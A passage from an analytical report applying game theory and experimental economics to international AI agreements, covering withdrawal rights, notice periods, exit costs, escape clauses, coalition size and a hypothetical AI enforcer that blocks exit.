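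But if members can leave at once and without penalty, the agreement again depends on their being patient. A state that wants to race can withdraw first, getting 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that, the same as a cheat would get without an enforcer. Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that compliance becomes "a moot issue" if nothing deters states from staying out.

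A notice period delays the gain from leaving, but the delay alone doesn't change an impatient state's decision. For a state with a δ of 0.4, staying is worth 5 in total and leaving at once is worth 5.67, a gain of 0.67. With two years' notice, the same gain is worth only about 0.11 today, but it is still positive because the delay discounts the later losses as much as the early profit. Delay would keep the state in only if leaving also caused some immediate loss.

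Notice helps more by warning the other members. If they are ready to race on the day the notice period ends, the departing state never gets the year in which it races alone. Its payoff drops from 3 to 1 immediately, so leaving is worse than staying for any state that cares about the future at all.

It is doubtful that states would carry out the threat to race forever. A set of results called the folk theorems shows that repeated play can sustain almost any outcome, including full cooperation, if the players are patient enough. Barrett objects that these results assume the parties never renegotiate. After a breach or an exit, the remaining states would often rather repair the agreement than impose a punishment that also hurts them, and with three or more players this preference can make full cooperation impossible.

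Models that let players leave disagree about whether the option to leave helps cooperation. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player can escape retaliation by leaving one opponent for another, and for some payoffs mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb give players who part a fixed payoff for living alone, and find more scope for cooperation when that payoff is neither too high nor too low. A state that left an AI agreement would fit neither model exactly. Any new rivals would know its past, unlike in the first model, and its former partners could still race against it, unlike in the second.

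### Why stable agreements are often small or shallow

With more than two states, theorists also ask how many will belong. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce. Such an agreement is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving. In an agreement with *k* members, each gets at least as much as it would get outside an agreement of the other *k* − 1.
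- No outsider gains by joining. Each outsider gets at least as much as it would get as member number *k* + 1.

Barrett's 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization uses an example of ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Every country benefits from all pollution cuts but pays only for its own. Members of the agreement choose the cuts that are best for the group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

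| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries are members, one that leaves raises its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. Leaving continues to raise a country's payoff until three members remain. Each of those three would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left, and an outsider that joined them would see its payoff fall from 6,200 to 5,600. The stable agreement therefore has three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

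Large agreements fail in this model because the punishment for leaving is weak. When the first country leaves, each of the other nine lowers its cuts only from 400 units to 360. They could threaten to stop cutting altogether, but that would hurt them too, so the country that left wouldn't believe the threat.

Diplomats can get more countries to join by asking less of them, which produces agreements that are broad but shallow. Barrett suspected in 1995 that even the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was partly of this kind. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites an American government estimate that the required cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country made them, so the United States would have had good reason to act without a treaty. By 1999 Barrett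 gave more credit to the protocol's threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out.

The limit of three members comes from the assumed costs and benefits. Other assumptions in the same report give stable agreements of any size from none to all. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, real environmental agreements have 25 members on average. Many may be this large because they are shallow, but there are other explanations. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, assume that countries invest less in clean technology when they expect to renegotiate soon. A long agreement avoids this problem, and in their model only large groups commit to a long agreement, which gives countries a reason to join. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) find that the effect disappears if quickly installed clean technology is cheap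 enough.

Differences between countries don't necessarily help. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large agreements are stable only if they include countries that contribute little.

An AI agreement would have one advantage over these treaties, because few states can develop frontier models and small groups can deter free riding more easily. But a country that stayed out of an AI agreement might overtake its members, whereas one that stays out of a pollution treaty only gets cleaner air at others' expense. An enforcer that blocked exit could keep members who would gain by leaving, but it would not attract outsiders.

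### How one exit can lead to others

In Barrett's pollution example, each departure makes the next less tempting, so departures stop on their own. In an arms race, each departure may instead make the next more tempting, because it adds a rival and makes restraint more dangerous for the remaining members. Each state's decision then depends mainly on how many others stay.

Suppose ten states belong to an agreement. State 1 would stay even if it were the only member, state 2 would stay only if at least one other state did, state 3 only if at least two others did, and so on up to state 10, which would stay only if all nine others did. No state wants to leave while all ten are members.

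Now suppose that state 1 leaves because of a change of government. State 10 then has only eight partners, so it leaves too. State 9 needs eight and now has seven, so it follows, and the departures continue down to state 2, which leaves because it has no partners left. The result depends on which state leaves first. If state 5 leaves first, states 10 to 6 follow, but the other four stay. If state 10 leaves first, no other state follows.

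The most damaging member to lose is therefore the one that needed the others least. Losing the most nervous members does the least harm in this example, although a government looking for early signs of collapse would naturally watch them.

If no state needs more than six other members to stay, the agreement is much more stable. After any three exits, seven members remain and each still has six partners, so all of them stay. A fourth exit could set off further exits. Drafters might lower the number of partners a state needs by offering it security guarantees or better monitoring of the states that leave.

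Counting members this way treats them as equals, but an AI agreement might depend mainly on China and the United States. Real governments' thresholds are also unknown, perhaps even to the governments themselves until another member leaves.

A notice period can slow such a chain, because members have time to talk before any withdrawal takes effect. It can also make states give notice sooner, because once one does, a worried partner may follow at once to avoid being bound after the first has left. States can usually revoke these protective notices.

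Some treaties are deliberately written so that one member's breach or exit can end them for everyone. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 banned four powers from hunting seals at sea. If one broke the ban and they could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice that would end the whole treaty nine months later. Barrett considers this a strong deterrent, since all four were better off with the treaty. Three regional locust-control agreements end if membership falls below three, unless the last two members choose to continue and the FAO's governing conference approves. A rule that ends an agreement for everyone deters members from leaving for selfish gain, but it is a poor design if a member might leave for reasons unrelated to the others.

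### How much notice is enough

The other members are safe if they can be ready before the departing state has the forbidden capability. Counting from the day it gives notice, this requires:

notice period + breakout time ≥ the others' response time

The remaining members might respond by restarting their own AI programmes or preventing the departing state from using its lead. If breakout takes 4 months and the response takes 10, the notice period must be at least 6 months. With only 3 months' notice, the departing state would have the capability 7 months after giving notice, and the others would be exposed for the next 3 months.

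A state can shorten its breakout time by preparing secretly before it is free of the agreement. If this preparation cut breakout to 1 month, the other members would need 9 months' notice. If the state secretly trained the model while still a member, even 10 months' notice might come too late, and the others' safety would depend on detecting the training.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a secret breakout. Two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader stays ahead only if it can detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up, or if the pause is due to end before then. A follower that restarts at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Computing power doubles every six months in the model even while both programmes are frozen, so a follower that restarts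 one year into the pause would take only 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years would take 5.7.

The same arithmetic applies when a member leaves openly. If the leader needed 10 months to respond, it would need no notice at the start of the pause, about 1.4 months' notice after one year and 4.3 months' after two. A treaty requiring one month's notice would be safe when signed but unsafe a year later. Drafters could lengthen the notice period over time or limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

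These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of what China or the United States could do. The time available also depends heavily on how similar the rivals are. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12.

Gan also asks when both countries would choose to pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, they would pay for the first 18.9 months of a three-year pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they would continue until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they would never begin. At the start, a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time is enough to deter it, because racing openly is so much worse than cooperating. A state that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement would offer little protection against a government that misjudged its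 interests.

The members could manage with less notice if they could respond faster. Aarne and Petrie argue that when verification is almost immediate, the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a defection, so the defector gains only a small lead. But the enforcer's design could slow that response. If the remaining members' chips stay locked until enough governments sign a release, the time spent collecting signatures adds to their response time.

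A long notice period can harm a member that has to respond to an outsider. Suppose a country that never joined would need 12 months to overtake the members, and a threatened member has a breakout time of 4 months. The threatened member can keep up only if it is free of the agreement within 8 months. Since the other members need at least 6 months' notice for their own safety, any notice period from 6 to 8 months would work. If the outsider needed only 8 months, the threatened member would have to be free within 4 months, and no notice period would protect everyone.

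This second case may be realistic. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, while the fastest plan for a much larger, one-gigawatt centre allows 12 months. If an outsider can build that quickly, the members would do better to raise the limit for all of them than to rely on individual withdrawal.

### How a known end date can undo cooperation

If the agreement between the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma is certain to end after ten years and has no enforcer, it fails at the start. In year ten, neither country has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. In year nine, both know they will race the next year whatever happens, so restraint gains them nothing and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

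Theorists call this backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the argument works even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end, as long as everyone knows a date by which it must be over. A clause that ended an agreement "no later than 2040" could therefore cause the same problem as a fixed date.

This reasoning would not hold under an AI enforcer, because neither country could race in year ten even if it wanted to. The problem would remain for anything the enforcer did not control, such as hiding chips, preparing for the day of expiry or sharing safety research. A right to leave would also bring the problem back if the other members could not respond in time. Each member would then want to leave shortly before the agreement ended, and rivals that foresaw this would want to leave even earlier.

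Uncertainty about when the agreement will end can prevent the collapse. If the agreement comes up for renewal every year, the risk of non-renewal acts like extra impatience, and cooperation requires δ multiplied by the chance of renewal to be at least one half. A country with a δ of 0.9 would cooperate as long as it thought renewal at least 56% likely each time. But if everyone can foresee a date after which renewal will be too unlikely, countries would again reason backward from that date. An early announcement that a major power will not renew could have the same effect.

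Backward induction also assumes that both sides are perfectly rational and know this about each other. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1982 result that relaxes this assumption. If each player thinks the other might not be fully rational, cooperation can survive in a long enough finite game, provided the payoffs meet some simple conditions. In experiments, people cooperate in the early rounds, and 10 to 20% typically still do in the last, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The same study tested 25 AI models in ten-round games, and some still cooperated most of the time at the end. Governments facing a military threat may act more on calculated self-interest than the people or the AI models did.

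*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. With the payoffs used here, cooperation lasts to the end of any game of three or more rounds. However, its players choose how reliably to follow one strategy throughout the game, so they cannot plan to defect only in the last round. Governments can plan for a known date, as Japan did when it designed the *Yamato* before the naval limits expired.

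A fixed end date can also make secret cheating less attractive. In Gan's three-year pause, a follower that secretly restarted work after about month 32 could not catch up before the leader resumed on schedule. The follower is therefore most tempted to cheat while enough of the pause remains for it to overtake the leader.

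## Models of whether states would join an agreement they cannot leave

An enforcer that blocked every withdrawal would stop an agreement from unravelling, but only after states had joined. In some models, a permanent commitment discourages governments from joining or makes them argue for years over its terms. In others, it makes them more willing to join, because a state that gives up its own right to leave also gains protection against its partners' leaving.

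### Setting the cost of leaving

Suppose a government thinks an AI agreement has an 80% chance of turning out well for it and a 20% chance of turning out badly, perhaps because a country outside the agreement catches up. Membership is worth 10 in good times and costs 60 in bad times, and staying out is worth 0. If the government can never leave, joining is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

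so it stays out, although it would probably have been content as a member.

Now suppose the government can leave at a loss of *k*. In bad times it would leave and lose *k* instead of 60. Joining is then worth 8 − 0.2*k*, so the government joins if *k* is below 40.

The other members also want the government to stay in good times. If leaving would then bring it 30 before the exit cost *k*, and staying would bring it 10, it will stay only if *k* is more than 20. Any exit cost between 20 and 40 therefore gives the government a reason to join and to stay.

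If leaving in good times would bring the government 60, no exit cost *k* works. Keeping the government from leaving would require a *k* of more than 50, and it would not join on those terms. If *k* were 30, the government would join because it could expect to gain by leaving later, but its partners would foresee this and refuse to sign.

A state might leave the agreement to gain a decisive lead in AI, which could be worth far more to it than the ordinary benefits of membership. To deter this, the penalty for leaving would have to take effect before the state gained the lead, for instance by making it surrender its chips. Sanctions imposed afterwards might have little effect on a state that already had the lead.

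Drafters could make a workable exit cost possible again by requiring a notice period long enough for the other members to prepare, which would shrink the prize. If the prize fell from 60 back to 30, any exit cost between 20 and 40 would work, as before. Sharing more of AI's benefits would also help. If membership in good times were worth 14 instead of 10, any exit cost between 46 and 56 would work even with a prize of 60.

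The treaty could also set a smaller penalty for leaving in bad times than in good times, say 30 instead of 55. But someone would then have to decide whether times were good or bad, which would revive the dispute over who judges a state's supreme interests. Alternatively, the treaty could reduce the loss from staying in bad times, for example by raising everyone's limits when an outsider catches up. If that cut the loss from 60 to 35, permanent membership would be worth 1, and the government would join even without a right to leave.

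### Escape clauses that states pay to use

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, reach a similar result for escape clauses, which let a country suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. In their model, two identical countries agree to keep trade barriers low, but domestic firms may press for protection in each period, and nobody can predict how hard. A government can comply, break the agreement and face retaliation forever, or use an escape clause, which lets it raise its barriers for one period, pay a penalty and return to the agreement.

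A government will use an escape clause only if the penalty is no greater than the value of the future cooperation it would lose by quitting. Suppose that value is 50. With a penalty of 20, the government complies when protection is worth less than 20 and pays the penalty when protection is worth more, so the agreement lasts. With a penalty of 1, it would use the clause constantly and the agreement would barely restrain it. With a penalty of 70, it would never use the clause and would quit for good when protection was worth 80. Unless governments value the future very highly, a shock that large will come eventually, so an escape clause with too high a penalty leads to the collapse it was meant to prevent.

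Trade history fits the prediction that states use an escape more often when the penalty for using it is smaller. The main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, required a government to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Duties against unfairly cheap imports carried no such penalty, and governments used them more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments reduced the penalty for using the main clause by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

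The evidence that escape clauses persuade states to join is weaker. Rosendorff and Milner mostly cite other scholars' judgement that many governments would not have signed the trade agreements without such clauses.

Adding an AI enforcer to the model would remove the option to quit. A government facing pressure worth 80 would then pay the penalty of 70, and the agreement would survive. A penalty set too high would harm the members rather than end the agreement, and governments that foresaw this might not join.

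Temporary escape clauses probably don't suit AI agreements, because a state could keep any model it trained while its obligations were suspended. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties have seldom allowed temporary suspension, and suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another reason may be that military gains are hard to reverse.

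### Why firm enforcement can delay agreement

States that want an agreement still have to settle its terms, and they have more reason to bargain hard over terms that will last. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this in two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and each state prefers a different one. Each holds out for its preferred deal, and both forgo the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

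If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If both are, the expected delay before one side gives in is

*g* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*))

where cooperation produces gains of 1 a year to divide, *g* is the part in dispute, *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. In Fearon's example all the gains are in dispute, each state loses 5 a year, and both discount the future by 10% a year. The expected delay is one year. With a discount rate of 1% it would be ten years, because the winner would value the better terms far into the future and waiting would cost little.

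A right to leave has much the same effect as impatience if a member can use it to reopen the terms. Suppose both governments discount the future by 3% a year and expect a 7% chance each year that someone will leave and force new talks. The value of winning the first negotiation falls by about 10% a year, and the expected delay before they agree is about a year. If nobody can leave, that value falls by only 3% a year, and the expected delay is more than three years.

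Strong enforcement could also increase the share of the gains in dispute. In Fearon's model, lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to sustain because the disadvantaged side is more tempted to cheat, which gives a state some protection against very bad terms. Suppose that only deals between 40–60 and 60–40 would last without an AI enforcer. One fifth of the gains would then be in dispute, and the expected delay would be about ten weeks. If an enforcer could hold a state to any terms, all the gains would be in dispute and the expected delay would return to a year.

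The early Cold War gives this argument some support. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as evidence that the United States was holding out for better terms, although neither side could then monitor the other well enough to enforce much of an agreement. Satellites made monitoring easier in the 1960s, and negotiators of the first strategic arms agreements argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

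The model probably exaggerates the risk of delay. It allows only two possible deals, and the formula gives the longest average delay among several possible outcomes. If states can propose any division and know how much delay would harm each other, the standard models predict immediate agreement. When they don't know this, long standoffs are possible again, since a state can show that delay does it little harm by holding out.

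Fear of exclusion can also speed up agreement. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. The United States and China could put similar pressure on smaller states in talks on AI, but not on each other. A more dangerous race would push both of them to settle sooner, because each would lose more by holding out. If each lost 10 a year instead of 5, the expected delay in Fearon's example would fall to six months.

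Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses also reduce delay in bargaining, because the first bargain no longer fixes each side's gains forever. Governments that cannot predict when they will need the clause also have less reason to fight over its terms. This argument is strongest when both sides expect to need the clause about equally often, because a country that thinks only its rival will use it has little reason to offer it.

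### Renegotiation when nobody knows who will gain

An agreement may also need flexibility because its members don't yet know how it will divide the gains. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that learn this through experience and can then renegotiate. In the model, the more uncertain states are at the start, the more they benefit from a limited term with planned renegotiation.

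For example, suppose an agreement between two states produces gains of 20 a year for ten years, but one state turns out to get 15 a year and the other 5. Each could get 6 a year outside the agreement. Under fixed terms, the unlucky state would receive 50 in total, less than the 60 it could get outside, so it would leave or cheat. If the two agreed to reset the split to 10 each after five years, it would receive 75 and have reason to stay. An AI enforcer could hold the unlucky state to the fixed terms anyway, so renegotiation would then matter mainly for persuading cautious states to join.

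Planned renegotiation is less useful when many things besides the agreement affect the results, a problem Koremenos calls noise. An AI agreement might be very noisy. A member whose AI industry fell behind could blame the treaty, but the cause might be poor investment or a rival's scientific discovery, and the member might still not know which after several years.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while several African countries expected their production to grow. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited term resolved an otherwise intractable dispute over quotas. Members changed the quotas when they renegotiated the agreement in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States, which joined to support Latin American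 economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused an agreement with no end date.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that states generally choose agreements of limited duration more often when they face greater uncertainty. The finding cannot show how many governments would have refused a permanent version.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits the model. America's European allies insisted that it initially last only 25 years, partly because they feared for their economies, according to *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Networked Nonproliferation*. States that rely on AI for growth could worry about a permanent limit on chips for the same reason.

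However, renegotiation protects a state only if it still has bargaining power when the talks begin. Brazil could lose some of its quota, but no coffee exporter could use a few good years to make all the others powerless. A state that had pulled far enough ahead in AI by the time the first agreement expired could dictate the next one.

### Why a state may want its partners bound

The exit-cost example left out the risk that a partner might leave. With an exit cost of 30, joining was worth 2 to the government, while permanent membership was worth −4. Suppose a partner's departure would lower the agreement's value to the government by 60. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance of this, the expected loss is 6, so the agreement with an exit is also worth −4. If it thinks the chance is higher, it would prefer an agreement that nobody can leave, although it would still refuse both if staying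 out were worth 0.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) gives a stronger version of this argument, using an analogy to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing a contract before a fire, but not afterwards, when one of them would give up money for nothing. Rivals in AI could likewise agree to share the future while neither knows who will win.

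In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of almost everything. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units a value of 2 and 10,000 units a value of 4. The race therefore has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, which has a value of about 3.7.

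If both countries could leave freely, the winner would leave once the race was decided and take 10,000 units instead of 5,000, and the loser would be left with 1. Before the race, each side would therefore value the deal at 2, the same as having no deal. To keep the winner in, the penalty for leaving would have to exceed half of what it had won, and the enforcer would have to be strong enough to impose that penalty on the most powerful state in the world.

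A country could have reason to sign even if the agreement might be broken. Suppose it worries that only its rival could break the agreement, and that it would then be left with a single unit. On these figures, it should still sign if it thinks the chance of this happening is below about 46%.

All this depends on both governments being risk-averse, which means they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. A government that cared only about the average would value 5,000 units for certain about the same as an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Leaders may be very risk-averse if they think a partial share would secure most of what their country needs, but they may not be if they see their rival's survival as a threat.

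The insurance argument also favours signing early. Forethought shows that the gains from sharing tend to shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer. A country that is ahead may want to wait, but its rival can offer it a larger share to sign now, so in theory neither should delay. They might still delay because, as in Fearon's model, each may hold out in the hope that the other will accept the smaller share.

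Signing early means deciding before either government understands what it is giving up. Forethought considers limiting a deal to resources that will be useful within about 20 years and negotiating the rest later. It notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources were worth. But both sides might race to become stronger before talks resumed, and the first deal could collapse. Forethought is unsure whether any such bargain could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not.

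Governments benefit from being able to revise the rules when they don't know how well the rules will work, and from binding the winner in advance when they don't know who will win. An AI agreement would involve both kinds of uncertainty, so its members might fix the division of power for a long time while leaving technical limits open to amendment.

### How a long commitment can bring in holdouts

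In Battaglini and Harstad's model of environmental agreements, countries have a reason to join because a group will make a long commitment only if it is large. They want a long commitment because it stops their partners from soon reopening the talks and demanding deeper cuts from countries that have invested in clean technology.

If an important country stays out, the others sign a short-term agreement and hope to include it next time. The holdout can benefit from the others' cuts only until the next round of talks, so it has less reason to stay out.

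Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this by starting with a short term and moving to a much longer one once both China and the United States had joined. This approach would be riskier than in the environmental case, because the short first term would have to end before a holdout could overtake the members. The model concerns long commitments rather than permanent ones, so it does not show that removing the end date would attract more members.

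### What a state expects if it stays out

The exit-cost example assumed that staying out was worth 0. If the government instead expected staying out to lead to an AI race with an average payoff of −10, it would accept even permanent membership worth −4. An exit cost could then also work when the prize for leaving was 60, because any exit cost above 50 would keep the government in and no exit cost, however high, would stop it from joining.

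Rivals can have very different expectations about the race. The table extends Forethought's example to cases where one country is more likely to win. It shows the smallest guaranteed share each country would accept instead of racing, assuming both agree on the odds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Follower's minimum share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
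| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

A permanent agreement is least attractive to the country that expects to win. The leader would accept an even split only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 92%. A country that is behind but expects to catch up may also refuse, which may be why the Soviet Union refused in 1946, when its own bomb programme was under way. A country that is behind and expects to lose should accept almost any share, provided it trusts the enforcer to protect that share.

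A country with no chance of winning the AI race may do best by staying out if the agreement will go ahead without it and outsiders can still buy advanced chips, because it would benefit from the others' restraint. If the members control the supply of chips and sell only to each other, the country may have to sign even if it thinks the terms are bad. Its signature would then show that it considered exclusion worse, but would be poor evidence that it wanted a commitment it could never end.

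Rivals may also disagree about their odds of winning. If the United States and China each thought they had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 63%, and no division could satisfy both, whatever the exit terms. But if they also thought there was a 10% chance that the race would end in a disaster that left each of them with a single unit, each would settle for about 26%, and both would prefer a permanent even split to racing.

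## Laboratory experiments on joining, leaving and binding enforcement

Formal models mostly assume that players work out what is best for themselves and do it. Experimenters can test this by putting people under similar rules, usually students playing for small sums. Many use the *public goods game*, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

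### Accepting enforcement

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between two groups playing this game, only one of which allowed members to pay to punish others for contributing too little. Players avoided the group with punishment at first, but MindBlog (2006), a blog that describes the experiment, reports that they gradually moved there and left the other group empty. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the experiment with language models, reports that by the final rounds of the 2006 experiment about 93% had chosen punishment and 86% were contributing at least three quarters of their tokens.

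These players could move back whenever they liked, so the result is evidence that people will accept enforcement they can leave. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested a stricter arrangement in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 20 points each and said whether they would join an organisation. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if they all confirmed. All the members' points then went into a shared pot, so they had no further choice that round, while players outside could keep theirs. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in another. Of the 164 participants, 88 could form organisations and the rest played the game without that option.

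The theory of stable coalitions favours organisations of three members in the low-return version and two in the high-return version, with the other players free-riding. Players formed an organisation in 43% of low-return rounds and 60% of high-return rounds. Contrary to this theory, most of these organisations included all four players (83% in the low-return version and 68% in the high-return version).

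Players often refused to form an organisation unless all four joined. In the low-return version, each member of a three-player organisation would earn about 23 points and the outsider up to 44. Three volunteers went ahead only 23% of the time, while four went ahead 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. However, players lost little by refusing, because those without an organisation still contributed about 4 points each and earned 22.5 on average. In the high-return version, they lost about 5 points by refusing, and three volunteers went ahead 37% of the time.

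A state might likewise refuse to accept an AI enforcer while a rival stayed outside, even if it would gain by joining. The state would have a better reason than the players did, because the rival could use its freedom from enforcement to overtake the members.

The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the low-return version. In the high-return version, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. When high-return groups failed to form an organisation, they contributed only 8.5. A failed attempt at binding enforcement may therefore damage voluntary cooperation, although the groups that failed may have contained less cooperative people.

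Membership in these organisations lasted for one round. *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback* describes a commitment closer to permanent AI enforcement. In a game about a shared resource, players could sign a contract that let a computer invest all their money in every round. The contract took effect only if the whole group signed. Groups with this option cooperated more, but in some of them not everyone signed. Players who only promised to cooperate became less cooperative over time.

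### Whether easier terms attract more members

Some theorists expect an agreement to attract more members if it asks less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* with 500 students, who played ten rounds that counted in groups of ten. A selfish player would have contributed 5 units, but the group would have earned most if everyone had contributed 50. In three of the five versions of the game, players chose in each round whether to join a coalition.

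| Rule | Average members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition; everyone contributes freely | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimums and the lowest binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten players must take part, and the lowest proposal binds them | 10 | 22.1 |

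Theory predicts a coalition of three under the full requirement, and the observed size was close to that. Theory also predicts that halving the requirement could sustain a coalition of six, but in the experiment the lower requirement attracted no extra members and made the outcome worse. More players joined when members could set the terms after learning how many others had joined. This also protected members, since any of them could lower the minimum if too many players had stayed out.

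That protection had drawbacks, because larger coalitions chose minimums further below what would have been best for them, and players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm conclude in the published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), that voluntary coalitions achieve less cooperation than compulsory participation. Nobody can compel the United States or China to join an AI agreement, so the voluntary versions are the relevant ones. Drafters could settle the membership first and then let members vote on the limit for training runs, but if the least strict proposal won, one member could make the limit meaningless.

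Paying for enforcement may also cause problems. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which coalition members could break their commitments but could also fund an outside enforcer. Contrary to theory, average contributions fell when members had to pay for enforcement themselves.

### Changing the cost of leaving

Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, varied how attractive it was to leave a partnership. Their 316 participants played 32 rounds in pairs. In each round, they chose between a joint project and working alone, then decided how much effort to make. Success depended partly on luck, so a player whose project failed could not tell whether the partner had made little effort.

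When working alone paid nothing, both partners were in the joint project in 98% of rounds. That share fell to 87%, 63% and then 30% as working alone became more rewarding. The joint project paid about 8 units a round in every version, so the freedom to leave did not make the surviving partnerships better. Average earnings fell from 7.9 units, when players could not leave or got nothing by leaving, to 7.2 when leaving was easiest.

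Many players left because they wrongly expected their partner to leave. At the moment of exit, they underestimated the chance that the partner would stay by 20 to 29 percentage points. In the two versions with the easiest exit, 103 of the 121 departures came from players who had recently expected enough effort from their partner to make staying worthwhile if the partner also stayed. This resembles the chain of exits in an arms race, except that here the fear that a partner would leave could start it alone. Members of an AI agreement might avoid some needless departures if they could regularly reassure each other that they intended to stay.

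The experiment favoured staying, because two hard-working partners could always do at least as well together as apart. The ability to leave would be worth much more if an AI agreement became dangerous for a member, as it might if an outsider caught up. Other experiments have also found benefits in a right to leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, studied the threat of leaving as a way to discourage free riding and found that voluntary participation helped. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which players cooperated more when they had an outside option. Those results are compatible with Gaudeul and colleagues' own, since a threat to leave can improve a partner's behaviour but also end partnerships worth keeping.

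Deer and Bayer (2016), in *Pledges of Commitment and Cooperation in Partnerships*, examined who should pay when a partnership ends. Their 314 participants played a two-person public goods game for 32 rounds. In most of the six versions, either partner could end the partnership after every fourth round and find someone new. In four versions, pairs could also pledge to stay together, and in three of those, ending a pledged partnership carried a fee. A fee of 400 units equalled what each member of a fully cooperative pair earned in two and a half rounds.

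| Cost of ending a pledged partnership | Average contribution, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No pledges available | 72 |
| Free | 77 |
| The one who leaves pays 400 | 70 |
| Each partner pays 200 | 72 |
| Each partner pays 400 | 78 |

When leaving was free, more than 80% of partnerships were pledged at any given time. Any fee reduced that share, which fits the prediction that a high exit cost discourages joining. Fees charged only to the leaver deterred fewer people than shared fees did, perhaps because players could avoid them by never leaving. But when only the leaver paid, pledged partners contributed less than players who had no option to pledge. Deer and Bayer think each partner exploited the other's reluctance to pay to separate.

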